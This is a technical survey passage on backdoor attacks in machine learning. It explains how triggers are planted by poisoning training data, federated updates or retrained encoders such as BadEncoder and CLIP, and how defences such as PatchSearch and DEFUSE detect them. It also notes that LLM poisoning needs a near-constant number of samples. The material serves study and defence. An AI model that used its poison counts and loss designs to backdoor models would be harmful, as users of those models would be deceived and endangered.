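# Backdoor attacks on self-supervised, federated, text-to-image and large language models

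## What is a backdoor, and what does an attacker need to plant one?

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a machine-learning model misbehave when its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, and otherwise has no effect. The trigger can be a small patch on a photograph, an odd word in a sentence or a whole topic of conversation. An attacker plants the backdoor by tampering with the model's training data or by altering the model itself. Many authors call a backdoor a "trojan". Researchers first demonstrated backdoors in neural networks in 2017, using image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. They have since planted them in image models that learn without labels, models that many participants train together, text-to-image generators and the large language models behind chatbots.

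The word comes from ordinary software, where a backdoor is malicious code that, for example, admits anyone who types the attacker's password. A backdoored neural network usually contains no extra code to inspect. The backdoor is stored in the same numerical parameters the model uses for its legitimate tasks, and the model behaves normally in tests without the trigger.

### Stamped pictures and false labels

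A supervised image classifier learns from labelled pictures. Training adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs match the labels, without checking whether the labels are correct. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a customer who pays an outside firm to train a network. The customer specifies the architecture, receives the trained parameters and accepts them if the network is accurate enough on pictures the customer has kept back. A dishonest firm stamps a small pattern on copies of randomly chosen training pictures, gives the copies a false label and trains the network on the enlarged set.

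You can picture a backdoored network as two networks side by side, one that classifies and one that detects the trigger, with a switch at the end that chooses the answer. The customer fixed the architecture, so the trainer can't add a second network and has to make a single set of parameters do both jobs. Gu and colleagues showed that this is possible on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using one bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. They tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. Error on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network failed to give the attacker's answer on at most 0.09% of triggered digits.

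The next experiment used American traffic signs, with a yellow square, a bomb or a flower as the trigger, each about the size of a Post-it note. The three backdoored networks classified between 90% and 94% of the marked stop signs as speed limits, while their average accuracy on clean signs stayed within three points of the 90% achieved by the network without a backdoor. With the bomb trigger, however, accuracy on real speed-limit signs fell from 88% to 76%, which a careful customer might have noticed. A photograph of a real stop sign with a Post-it note on it was also classified as a speed limit.

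The backdoor even survived some retraining. When Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored American network on clean Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% without the trigger and 61.6% with it. The trigger lowered the accuracy of a network without the backdoor by only 2.5 points. They had found a few groups of neurons that responded only to the trigger. Multiplying the input weights of those neurons by 20 before handing over the network lowered accuracy with the trigger to 45.1%, but also lowered accuracy on clean signs to 68.3%. Persistence is how well a backdoor survives further training on clean data.

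Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed a much weaker attacker than a firm that runs the whole training. This attacker knows neither the network nor its training set and can only add a few pictures to that set. They tested the attack on face recognition, using a dataset of around 600,000 pictures of 1,283 people. The attacker added pictures of faces wearing a certain pair of sunglasses, all labelled as one chosen person, so that the system would recognise other people wearing those glasses as that person. Fifty-seven such pictures were enough for a success rate above 90%. A trigger blended into the entire picture, such as a cartoon or random noise, took 115 pictures to get above 80%. Five pictures were enough when the attacker wanted only a single photograph, or noisy versions of it, to be recognised as the chosen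 person.

A trigger can also be designed to work only under certain conditions. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a US intelligence community research programme that built 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored, to test detection methods. Some of its image triggers were a tint over the whole image, and others worked only on one class of object, in one part of the picture or in one colour. To teach a network such a condition, the builders also trained it on correctly labelled images with the trigger in the wrong place or on the wrong object.

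### The objective

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Learning*, a survey of the field, wrote attacks of this kind as one optimisation problem. Their version has a further term for how noticeable the trigger is, which drops out for BadNets. In slightly simplified notation, the rest is:

$$\min_{w}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_c}\,\ell\big(f_w(x),\,y\big)\;+\;\lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_p}\,\ell\big(f_w(T(x)),\,y_t\big)$$

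Here $w$ is the model's parameters, and training searches for the values that minimize the sum. $f_w(x)$ is the model's output for an input $x$, and $y$ is the correct label. The loss $\ell$ increases as the output gets further from the label it is compared with. $D_c$ is the set of clean training examples, $D_p$ is the set of poisoned ones, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a set. $T(x)$ is the input with the trigger added, and $y_t$ is the attacker's target label. Minimizing the left-hand term trains the model to label clean inputs correctly, while minimizing the right-hand term trains it to give triggered inputs the target label. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts relative to the first.

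Whoever runs the training can choose $\lambda$, but someone who only supplies data cannot. Ordinary training gives every example the same weight, so $\lambda$ equals the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. With one poisoned example per hundred clean ones, $\lambda$ is 0.01. A weight this small can be enough because the two terms barely conflict. Clean pictures do not contain the trigger, and a large network has spare capacity to learn one more rule. Li and colleagues attribute backdoors to this spare capacity. The two terms still conflict a little, since in the digit experiments a larger share of poisoned pictures made the backdoor more reliable but the network slightly less accurate on ordinary digits.

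### What is not a backdoor

In this report, data poisoning means planting a backdoor through the training data alone. Attackers can also poison data without a trigger, either to make a model worse overall or to make it misclassify one particular image. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) distinguishes targeted poisoning, which changes the model's output for one chosen input, from a backdoor, which changes it for any input that contains the trigger.

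An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually by a search against the finished model, so that a network trained without tampering gets it wrong. A backdoor attacker chooses the trigger in advance and needs no search, but must have some control over the training or the model. The two can look alike from the outside, and Reese and colleagues report that their test builders had to harden models against adversarial examples to keep the two distinct.

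In a prompt injection attack, the attacker places instructions in text that a language model reads, such as a web page it has to summarise, so that the model follows them instead of the user's. The attack does not change the model's parameters, so NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists it as a separate class in its taxonomy of attacks.

When the trigger is a sticker or a set of pixels, the attacker must control both the training data and the test data, so as to add the trigger to the input later. NIST writes that backdoor attacks are the only ones to require both, but that is too narrow as a definition. Li and colleagues describe "semantic" backdoors, whose trigger is something that occurs in ordinary pictures, such as a green car. Any user can set off such a backdoor by accident, without the attacker being present.

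### Three kinds of access

An attacker can get a backdoor into a model by supplying data, by taking part in training, or by handing over a finished model.

Chen and colleagues consider an attacker who only supplies data. The victim controls everything else and could in principle inspect the data, clean it or change the training.

Taking part in training matters most in federated learning, where many participants compute updates on their own data and a server combines them. In *HPE* (2026), an attack on federated image encoders, the malicious participant knows the architecture and the current shared model, and can change its local data, loss function and training procedure at will. In *FedGraph* (2026), which concerns federated fine-tuning of language models, the attacker can also choose which updates to upload. In the objective, a participant sets $\lambda$ for its own share of the training.

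In model tampering, the attacker hands over a finished model, as the dishonest trainer does in BadNets. The attacker can retrain a model on poisoned data before passing it on, edit its parameters directly or, more rarely, alter its architecture. The recipient may have only the model itself to inspect, and cannot inspect even the model if it is behind a paid interface.

NIST classes both malicious federated updates and tampered models as "model poisoning", and *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) groups them similarly, because in both cases the attacker manipulates parameters. However, a server combines a participant's changes with everyone else's, while users receive a published model exactly as its publisher left it.

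These attackers have different kinds of access across the four settings. A later section covers how often each kind occurs in practice.

| Setting | Supplying data | Taking part in training | Handing over a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image models trained without labels | Pictures, with or without captions, collected from the web | Only where several parties train the model jointly | A published encoder on which others build |
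| Federated learning | The participant's own local data | The update sent to the server: the characteristic risk | A tampered starting model |
| Text-to-image models | Captioned pictures collected from the web | Only under joint training | A published generator, or one component of it |
| Large language models | Web text, example answers, preference ratings | Only in federated fine-tuning | A published model, retrained or edited |

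### Measuring an attack

An attacker needs both a high attack success rate and high clean performance. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. For a classifier, Abbasi and colleagues write it as the probability that $f_w(T(x)) = y_t$ for a test input $x$. Clean performance is how well the model does on inputs without the trigger, usually measured by accuracy for a classifier.

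Success rates from different papers may not be comparable, because they are not always measured the same way. If the test pictures include some that already belong to the target class, an accurate model with no backdoor will "succeed" on those, giving a 10% success rate with ten equally common classes. To guard against another misleading result, Chen and colleagues also test a wrong pair of glasses, which should have no effect. *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Saha, Tejankar and colleagues, 2021) reports the number of test pictures wrongly assigned to the target class. For generated pictures or text, researchers must first decide what counts as success.

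The poison count is the number of poisoned examples in a training set, and the poison rate is their share of the set. If an attacker gets 250 poisoned examples into a set of 100,000, the rate is 0.25%. In a set of 100 million, the same 250 examples are 0.00025%, and the attacker would need 250,000 to keep the rate at 0.25%. A defender who checks 1,000 random examples would find two or three poisoned ones on average in the smaller set, but in the larger set would find none about 399 times out of 400.

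Only experiments can show whether an attack's success depends on the fraction of training data that is poisoned or on the number of poisoned samples. If the fraction matters, an attacker needs more poisoned samples as the dataset grows, which makes models trained on more data harder to attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that success depends on the number for language models, across training sets from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

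Even a correct overall poisoning rate can mislead, because the poisoned pictures may all carry one person's name. Fifty pictures among 600,000 are fewer than one in 10,000. But Chen and colleagues' dataset held an average of about 470 pictures per person, so fifty added under an average target's name would make up about a tenth of that person's pictures.

### Training without a label to change

Even in supervised learning, an attacker can plant a backdoor without falsifying labels. In "clean-label" attacks, the poisoned pictures keep their correct labels, though Li and colleagues note that such attacks usually work less well. Outside supervised learning, the training data often contain no such labels to falsify.

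**Image models trained without labels.** This training produces an encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers called its embedding. Contrastive learning adjusts the encoder so that two random crops or recolourings of one picture get similar embeddings and unrelated pictures get different ones. The attacker can't change the labels, because they are used only later, when someone else trains a small downstream classifier on the embeddings. Saha and colleagues therefore put the trigger only on pictures of the target category and rely on the encoder to learn to associate the two. Other encoders, the best known being CLIP, learn from pictures paired with captions. A false caption resembles a false label, but Carlini and Terzis point out that the attacker can only try to move the picture's embedding and hope that a later classifier will assign it to the intended class. Training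 may also move the caption's embedding towards the picture's, which doesn't help the attacker. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026), a review, says that these attacks distort the geometry of the embeddings, whereas a supervised attack need only move the boundary between classes.

**Federated learning.** In each round, the server sends the current shared model to chosen participants, who train it on their private data and return the results for the server to average. If the data have labels, a malicious participant can falsify them, as in BadNets, but averaging dilutes the effect. With a hundred equally weighted participants, each participant's change is divided by a hundred. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) reports that averaging cancels most of a naive attacker's contribution and that the shared model soon loses the backdoor, so its attack scales up the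 submitted model.

**Text-to-image models.** Most text-to-image models are diffusion models. During training, a network learns to predict the random noise added to an image, guided by an embedding of the image's caption. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by a prompt. The model doesn't output class labels, so the attacker's target is a particular image, an object or a style instead of a single label $y_t$. An attacker can falsify the captions or images in the training data, or tamper with the text encoder, which turns prompts into embeddings.

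**Large language models.** Pretraining, the long initial phase on broad text, teaches a model to predict each token from those before it. The text itself supplies the correct answers, so an attacker whose document enters the training data has written both the trigger and what follows it, and has no separate label to falsify. Post-training then shapes how the model follows instructions and what it refuses. It starts with example prompts and answers, where the answer takes the place of the label. Often, people or other models then compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. An attacker can mark the worse answer as better, which comes closest to the original recipe. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) treats each of these stages as a separate point of attack. A backdoor planted at an early stage has to persist through all the later ones to reach users.

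## How can a backdoor enter an image model trained without labels?

An attacker can backdoor an image encoder by adding marked pictures to the data it learns from, or by retraining a finished encoder and passing it on. In both cases the downstream classifier inherits the backdoor through the embeddings, even if the victim trains it on clean pictures with correct labels. Poisoning the data requires much less access than retraining the encoder, but it has succeeded much less often.

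### Two views of one picture

SimCLR, a widely used contrastive method, makes two randomly altered copies, or views, of each picture in a batch. Two views of the same picture are a positive pair. A small extra network turns the embedding of each view into a vector $z$. For a positive pair $i$ and $j$, Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, give the loss as:

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau\big)}$$

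Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The sum runs over all the other views in the batch, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. SimCLR lowers the loss by pulling positive pairs together and pushing other views away. Some related methods, such as BYOL and SimSiam, only pull positive pairs together. MSF also pulls a picture towards its nearest neighbours.

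Any feature that both views share can help the encoder match them. If one crop of a photograph shows a dog's head and the other its hind leg, the encoder has to learn a lot about dogs to match them. A printed pattern that appears in both crops looks almost the same in each, so the encoder can match them much more easily by detecting it.

### A patch on one category

Saha and colleagues based their attack on this shortcut. They used ImageNet-100, which has about 1,300 photographs in each of 100 categories. They pasted a trigger, a small square of blurred random colours, at random positions on half the photographs of one category (about 650, or 0.5% of the set). After training an encoder on all the photographs, they trained a simple classifier on its embeddings, using clean photographs and correct labels for 1% of the set. They repeated this with ten pairs of category and trigger.

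They then pasted the trigger on all 5,000 validation pictures. Fifty of these belong to the target category, which leaves 4,950 that the classifier could wrongly assign to it. The averages over the ten pairs were:

| Training method | False positives, clean encoder | False positives, backdoored encoder | Share of 4,950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 23 | 461 | 9.3% |
| BYOL | 15 | 1,442 | 29.1% |
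| MSF | 13 | 830 | 16.8% |
| Jigsaw | 47 | 58 | 1.2% |
| RotNet | 49 | 63 | 1.3% |
| Masked autoencoder | 13 | 82 | 1.7% |

Accuracy on clean pictures did not fall with any of the three methods that compare views, so a user who tested the classifier without the trigger would not have noticed the backdoor. But results varied widely between pairs. With BYOL, the classifier labelled 3,682 triggered pictures (74%) as gas masks when that was the target, but 289 (6%) as vacuum cleaners when that was the target. The attack failed with MSF when the target was Rottweilers, producing 14 false positives against 15 for the clean encoder. A better-trained classifier was more vulnerable on average. When the victim had labels for 10% of the pictures instead of 1%, the average share of triggered pictures labelled as the target rose to 12% for MoCo v2, 38% for BYOL and 30% for MSF.

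Two older methods, Jigsaw and RotNet, train a network to put shuffled pieces of a picture in order and to tell how far a picture has been rotated, respectively, rather than to compare views. The attack hardly affected them. Switching to them is still a poor defence, because their accuracy on clean pictures was only about 20%, against 50% to 60% for the methods that compare views.

A masked autoencoder learns by filling in hidden parts of a picture. It was more accurate than the others, but in this case Saha and colleagues had retrained the whole network on the labelled pictures, which might itself have weakened the backdoor. *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of such retraining on MoCo-v3, a newer method that does compare views, and found that false positives fell from 1,709 to 686. In their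 tests a retrained masked autoencoder had only 98, though on fewer categories, so the training method probably matters too.

The attack seems to need the trigger in both views of pictures from the target category. Random cropping sometimes cuts the trigger out of only one view, so the encoder might just be learning that a Rottweiler with the trigger should resemble a Rottweiler without it. Saha and colleagues tested this explanation by letting the trigger appear in only one of the two views, and false positives with MoCo v2 fell from 461 to 52. When they also put the trigger in both views of random pictures, so that the encoder would still learn what it looked like, there were 47 false positives.

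The attack also needs many poisoned images. With MoCo v2, poisoning the entire target category, or 1% of the training set, raised the average number of false positives to 1,683 (34%). With only 0.05% poisoned, or about 65 images, the backdoored encoder was almost indistinguishable from a clean one.

Saha and colleagues' experiment on the full ImageNet gives little support to their suggestion that a few hundred poisoned pictures might be enough even in a much larger dataset. The full ImageNet has 1,000 categories and 1.3 million pictures, so a whole category is only 0.1% of it. They put the trigger on every Rottweiler picture and got 1,013 false positives, about 2% of the validation pictures, compared with 52 for a clean encoder. About as many poisoned pictures had produced 34% on average in the smaller set. However, they tested only one pair of category and trigger, and the finer categories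 explain part of the drop. The five categories that gained most from the trigger were all dog breeds, so the trigger had moved pictures to roughly the right region of the embedding space.

An attacker would struggle to control half of all the pictures of a common object on the open web, and might do better to choose something that the rest of the data rarely shows. Tejankar and colleagues added 700 pictures of a single dish, all containing the trigger, to ImageNet-100, trained an encoder with BYOL and used it to classify a separate set of food photographs. The trigger made the classifier assign 3,127 of 5,000 pictures of other foods (63%) to that dish, compared with 28 when the encoder was clean.

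### Why the trigger and the category merge

Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, give a mathematical account of the effect. Let $x$ be a clean picture from the target category, $r$ the trigger and $x_*$ the picture with the trigger added. A superscript $+$ marks a second view. They assume that all embeddings have length one and that the embedding of a triggered picture is a simple mixture:

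$$f(x_*) = (1-\alpha)\,f(x) + \alpha\, f(r)$$

The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the trigger's share of the embedding. Training tries to make the two views of the triggered picture similar. Multiplying out their similarity gives:

$$f(x_*)^{\top} f(x_*^+) = (1-\alpha)^2 f(x)^{\top} f(x^+) + \alpha^2 f(r)^{\top} f(r^+) + \alpha(1-\alpha)\big[f(x)^{\top} f(r^+) + f(r)^{\top} f(x^+)\big]$$

The first term on the right compares two views of the clean picture, and the second compares two views of the trigger. The cross-term in square brackets compares the picture with the trigger. Training can raise this cross-term only by moving the embeddings of the trigger and the target category closer together.

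They then work out how close the two must come. Suppose training has brought the left-hand side to at least $1-\epsilon$, for some small $\epsilon$. The first two terms can't exceed $(1-\alpha)^2$ and $\alpha^2$, so the cross-term has to supply at least $2\alpha(1-\alpha)-\epsilon$. If the trigger looks the same in every view, it follows that

$$f(x)^{\top} f(r) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{\epsilon}{2\alpha(1-\alpha)}$$

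At test time the attacker adds the trigger to a picture $\tilde{x}$ from some other category. Embeddings of unrelated pictures are nearly perpendicular on average, so the content of $\tilde{x}$ contributes almost nothing to its similarity with $x$. What remains is the contribution of the trigger:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(\tilde{x}_*)^{\top} f(x)\big] \;\ge\; \alpha - \frac{\epsilon}{2(1-\alpha)}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, this lower bound is 0.4 at $\alpha = 0.5$, peaks at about 0.55 near $\alpha = 0.78$ and drops below zero by $\alpha = 0.95$. A faint trigger barely changes the image, while a very strong one obscures the target category during training, so the encoder can match the two views by the trigger alone.

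This argument depends largely on the mixing assumption. A mixture of two unit vectors has length one only if both point the same way, so requiring the mixture to have length one already forces the trigger and category vectors to align. Cosine similarity ignores length, so in practice two views could match perfectly while the trigger and category vectors still pointed in different directions. Also, a falling lower bound doesn't prove that the similarity itself falls.

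Li and colleagues measured what share of a triggered picture's 100 nearest neighbours in embedding space belonged to the target category. As they strengthened the trigger, this share rose from 0 to 100% and then fell back to 0. The attack success rate also rose and fell, with a lag. In a supervised classifier, by contrast, success rose to nearly 100% and stayed there. The supervised network classified triggered pictures as the target category but embedded them in a separate cluster.

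### A trigger that survives cropping

If both views have to contain the trigger, a pattern that covers the whole picture should work better than a patch, which cropping can remove. CTRL, an attack by Li and colleagues, slightly strengthens certain frequencies in a picture's colour channels. This adds a repeating pattern that is too faint for people to see and survives in almost any crop.

With 1% of the training pictures poisoned, CTRL succeeded between 62% and 85% of the time on CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures in ten categories, depending on the training method. The range was 42% to 84% on CIFAR-100 and 20% to 39% on ImageNet-100. Clean encoders scored about 10% to 12%, 1% and 1.5% respectively, because the test pictures included the target category. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 each have a hundred categories, so 1% of the data is as many pictures as the whole target category contains.

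The paper's abstract nevertheless gives a success rate of at least 99%. That figure comes from a test on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, where the trigger was five times as strong as in the poisoned training images. In the same test, the attack succeeded 36% of the time with the trigger at its training strength. The paper's main results used twice the training strength. Strengthening the trigger at test time doesn't affect accuracy on clean images, but it makes the trigger easier to notice.

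Li and colleagues also reran the patch attack of Saha and colleagues on ImageNet-100, and got much lower figures than two other groups of experiments:

| Patch attack run by | Poison rate | Success rate by training method |
|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues | 0.5% | MoCo v2 9.3%, BYOL 29.1%, MSF 16.8% |
| Tejankar and colleagues | 0.5% | MoCo v2 14.2%, BYOL 42.0% |
| Li and colleagues | 1% | SimCLR 10.2%, BYOL 7.6%, SimSiam 5.5% |

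BYOL is the only method that all three studies used, and there Li and colleagues' rerun found a far weaker attack despite using twice the poison rate. The smaller trigger is probably a large part of the reason. Li and colleagues shrank the pictures to 64 by 64 pixels and describe a patch of about 5 by 5, which would cover 0.6% of the picture, compared with about 5% in the original study. Tejankar and colleagues, who followed the original procedure, also kept the patch away from the edges, where a crop is more likely to remove it. When Li and colleagues fixed the patch in a corner, the attack did no better than chance. Their rerun also used longer encoder training and a different downstream classifier.

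The comparison therefore doesn't show that CTRL's trigger is better than a patch of the original size. On ImageNet-100 with BYOL, CTRL reached 38% at a poison rate of 1%, while the original patch reached 29% and 42% at a rate of 0.5%. The CTRL paper's introduction also gives the earlier attack a success rate of 2% or less on ImageNet-100, which matches neither the published figures nor the paper's own rerun.

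### Retraining a finished encoder

The attacker in BadEncoder starts with a working encoder $f$ and trains a copy of it, $f'$, into a backdoored version. This requires a trigger $e$, a collection $D_s$ of unlabelled pictures and at least one reference picture $x_r$ of the target class, such as a photograph of a particular traffic sign found online. In the simplest case, with one target and one reference picture, the attacker minimizes $L_0 + \lambda_1 L_1 + \lambda_2 L_2$, where $s$ is cosine similarity and:

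$$L_0 = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_s}\, s\big(f'(x\oplus e),\, f'(x_r)\big)$$

$$L_1 = -\,s\big(f'(x_r),\, f(x_r)\big) \qquad\qquad L_2 = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_s}\, s\big(f'(x),\, f(x)\big)$$

Minimizing $L_0$ gives every triggered picture an embedding like that of the reference picture. $L_1$ keeps the reference picture's embedding close to the original, so a later classifier will still recognise the picture. Jia and colleagues call these two terms together the effectiveness loss. $L_2$, the utility loss, keeps the embeddings of clean pictures close to the originals.

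Jia and colleagues backdoored an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, then used it to build a classifier for GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset. The trigger, a white square in one corner, made the classifier predict the attacker's chosen sign 98.64% of the time, compared with 2.79% with a clean encoder. Accuracy on clean signs was 82.3%, up from 81.8% without the backdoor. The attack needed all three loss terms. Without $L_0$, success in a similar test fell from 99.7% to 9.5%, and without $L_1$ it fell to 59%. Without $L_2$, clean accuracy fell from 76% to 50%, and the attack also failed because the damaged classifier no longer recognised the reference picture.

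The method also worked on encoders that companies had released. Its success rate was 98.9% on traffic signs with an encoder Google had trained on ImageNet, and 99.3% with the image encoder of OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned pictures. One backdoored encoder could carry different triggers for three downstream tasks at once, with success rates between 93% and 100%.

These figures are much higher than those for poisoned pictures, but the attacker must obtain a clean encoder, retrain it and persuade someone to use the result. The attacker must also guess the victim's task and which class to target. The attacker does not need the original training data. With 10,000 photographs of food as $D_s$, the attack still succeeded on 93% of traffic signs, but only 85% of house numbers.

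The attack was more sensitive to the choice of reference picture. Jia and colleagues tried three photographs of trucks, one at a time, and got success rates of 99.7%, 11.6% and 0.2%. The downstream classifier had misclassified the second and third photographs, so it also put pictures carrying the trigger in the wrong class, not the one the attacker intended. Using all three photographs together raised the success rate to 99.2%.

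### Removing the backdoor

Defences designed for supervised classifiers did badly against these attacks. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a possible trigger for each class from a finished classifier and looks for one that stands out. It missed both CTRL and BadEncoder. Another detector, SCAn, looks for triggered pictures whose embeddings form a separate group. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, it caught 97% of triggered pictures when the backdoor was a patch in a supervised classifier, 63% when it was CTRL's pattern in a supervised classifier and 28% when it was CTRL in a self-supervised encoder. This is consistent with the account that CTRL mixes the embeddings of triggered and clean pictures, which SCAn needs to separate.

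Saha and colleagues proposed a defence based on distillation, in which a new network, the student, learns to imitate the suspect encoder. The student sees only clean pictures and learns to reproduce which of them the encoder treats as similar. Since it never sees the trigger, it has no occasion to learn the association. They tested this on MoCo v2 encoders with the higher poison rate of 1%:

| Clean pictures available, as a share of the training set | False positives | Accuracy on clean pictures |
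|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1,683 | 50.1% |
| 25% | 38 | 44.6% |
| 10% | 45 | 38.3% |
| 5% | 54 | 32.1% |

Distillation removed almost all of the backdoor even with few clean pictures, but accuracy fell by 5.5 to 18 points. A victim with many pictures known to be clean would lose the least accuracy, but most people train on web data because they don't have such a collection.

PatchSearch, a defence by Tejankar and colleagues, needs neither clean pictures nor labels. The defender first trains an encoder on the poisoned data and sorts the training pictures into 1,000 clusters by their embeddings. For each picture in a sample, the defender finds the small region that did most to put it in its cluster, pastes that region on other pictures and counts how many of them move to the same cluster. A trigger moves many more pictures than an ordinary region does. The defender then trains a classifier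 on the 20 most suspicious regions, uses it to find and delete similar pictures throughout the data, and trains a new encoder on the rest.

In tests with BYOL, PatchSearch found 98% of the poisoned pictures. About four in ten of the pictures it deleted were clean, but it deleted only about 1,100 of 127,000. False positives fell from 2,080 to 33, and accuracy hardly changed. A method called i-CutMix, which pastes pieces of other pictures into the training pictures, reduced false positives to 365 on its own and to 23 with PatchSearch.

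Some attacks were too weak for PatchSearch to find. For MoCo v2, the defenders had to search with an encoder that was easier to backdoor, then train the MoCo v2 encoder on the cleaned data. PatchSearch also assumes that the trigger is a patch smaller than the main object in the picture, but CTRL's trigger covers the whole picture, which leaves no small region to cut out. Someone who has only downloaded an encoder can't use PatchSearch either, because they have no training pictures to search.

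### Checking pictures as they arrive

Two defences from 2026 check each new picture instead of changing the suspect encoder. Neither requires knowledge of the trigger or access to the original training data.

*DEFUSE*, by Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026), tries to redraw a picture from its embedding. The defender adapts a text-to-image diffusion model so that the suspect encoder's embedding guides it in place of a text prompt. The embedding of a clean photograph of a dog should produce a dog, though perhaps in a different pose. If a trigger has moved the embedding to the attacker's target, such as a banana, the model will tend to draw that target or something meaningless. A separate, trusted encoder called DINOv2 then compares the original with the redrawn picture, and the defender flags the original if their content differs too much.

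DEFUSE scored between 0.81 and 0.96 across seven attacks on a measure that combines the share of triggered pictures a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scored about 0.5 in these tests. DEFUSE caught 85% of pictures with the patch trigger of Saha and colleagues, and 81% of its alarms were correct. The figures were 76% and 77% for CTRL, and 93% and 84% for BadEncoder.

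The tests appear to have contained about as many triggered pictures as clean ones, which is unlikely in practice. For the patch trigger, the figures imply that DEFUSE also flagged about 20% of clean pictures. If only one picture in a hundred had the trigger, then at the same error rates DEFUSE would flag about 23 clean pictures for every triggered picture it caught. When Chen and colleagues poisoned only 1% of the data and let each defence discard at most 10%, almost all the defences failed, though DEFUSE and one other defence still worked against an attack that poisons CLIP's captioned training pictures.

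An attacker who knows about DEFUSE can also add faint noise to a triggered picture so that the redrawn version matches it better. This lowered the chance that DEFUSE would rank a triggered picture as more suspicious than a clean one to 78%, though the defender raised it again to 90% by adding random noise. Replacing suspicious pictures with their redrawn versions was less useful. It cut the success of two attacks on CLIP from 95% and 89% to 8% and 0%, but the encoder then classified only 22% and 28% of the pictures correctly.

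*The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares a suspect encoder's embeddings with those of two trusted encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP 2. The name refers to the hypothesis that large encoders trained independently learn to represent the world in similar ways. If so, an encoder whose embedding of a picture differs sharply from the others' may have been manipulated. The defender passes clean pictures through all three encoders, then trains a network to distinguish sets of embeddings that all come from one picture from sets in which the suspect encoder's embedding comes from a different picture. A related network learns to repair embeddings by removing noise that the defender has added to clean ones, using the trusted embeddings as a guide.

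In tests on seven attacks against image encoders, including the patch attack, CTRL and BadEncoder, the repair cut the average success rate from 99.2% to 3.4%, though one attack still succeeded 18% of the time. The repaired encoder classified 66% of triggered pictures correctly, far more than DEFUSE recovered, but the two defenses were tested on different encoders and attacks. Without the repair, every attack succeeded more than 94% of the time, so these backdoors were much stronger than those Saha and colleagues planted with poisoned pictures alone.

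The accompanying proof shows that mismatched embeddings should, on average, score worse than matching ones, by a margin that grows with the information the encoders share. The proof covers only embeddings that belong to a different picture chosen at random, and an attacker who designs the backdoor with this defence in mind might produce a less obvious mismatch. The defence also needs trusted encoders that handle the victim's pictures well, and someone who has those could often use one instead of the suspect encoder. The method was far weaker against adversarial examples, 36% of which still worked on average after the repair.

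## How few poisoned captions does it take to backdoor an image-text model such as CLIP?

Researchers have backdoored image-text models by poisoning 75 to 300 of 3 million image-caption pairs, or 0.0025% to 0.01% of the data. An attacker who can write false captions needs to poison far fewer pictures than one who can only mark pictures of the target category. The patch attack of Saha and colleagues on uncaptioned pictures needed about 0.5%. Several defences stop most of these backdoors, but each has let some attacks through.

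### Matching pictures with captions

CLIP combines an image encoder $f$ with a text encoder $g$. Both produce embeddings of length one in the same space, so the product of two embeddings gives the cosine similarity between a picture and a sentence. Training takes a batch of $N$ pictures $a_j$ with their captions $b_j$ and lowers a loss like SimCLR's, with each picture and its caption as a positive pair:

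$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\langle f(a_j),\,g(b_j)\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{\langle f(a_j),\,g(b_k)\rangle/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{\langle f(a_j),\,g(b_j)\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{\langle f(a_k),\,g(b_j)\rangle/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction compares a picture's own caption with all the captions in the batch, and the second compares a caption's own picture with all the pictures in the batch.

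A trained CLIP model can classify pictures without further training. The user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a banana", and chooses the class whose caption is most similar to the picture. Researchers call this zero-shot classification. The user can also ignore the text encoder and train a linear classifier on the picture embeddings.

To plant a backdoor, the attacker puts a patch on a variety of pictures and pairs them with captions about the target class. The attacker wants training to move the embeddings of the patched pictures towards those of the captions, but it may do the reverse. To make this less likely, Carlini and Terzis used many different captions from the training set, all containing the target's name. If every poisoned pair had the same caption, training could match them all by moving that caption's embedding. With hundreds of captions, it would have to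 move each one, and ordinary pairs with similar captions would probably counteract those moves, so moving every picture that contains the patch is a simpler change.

### Three hundred pairs among three million

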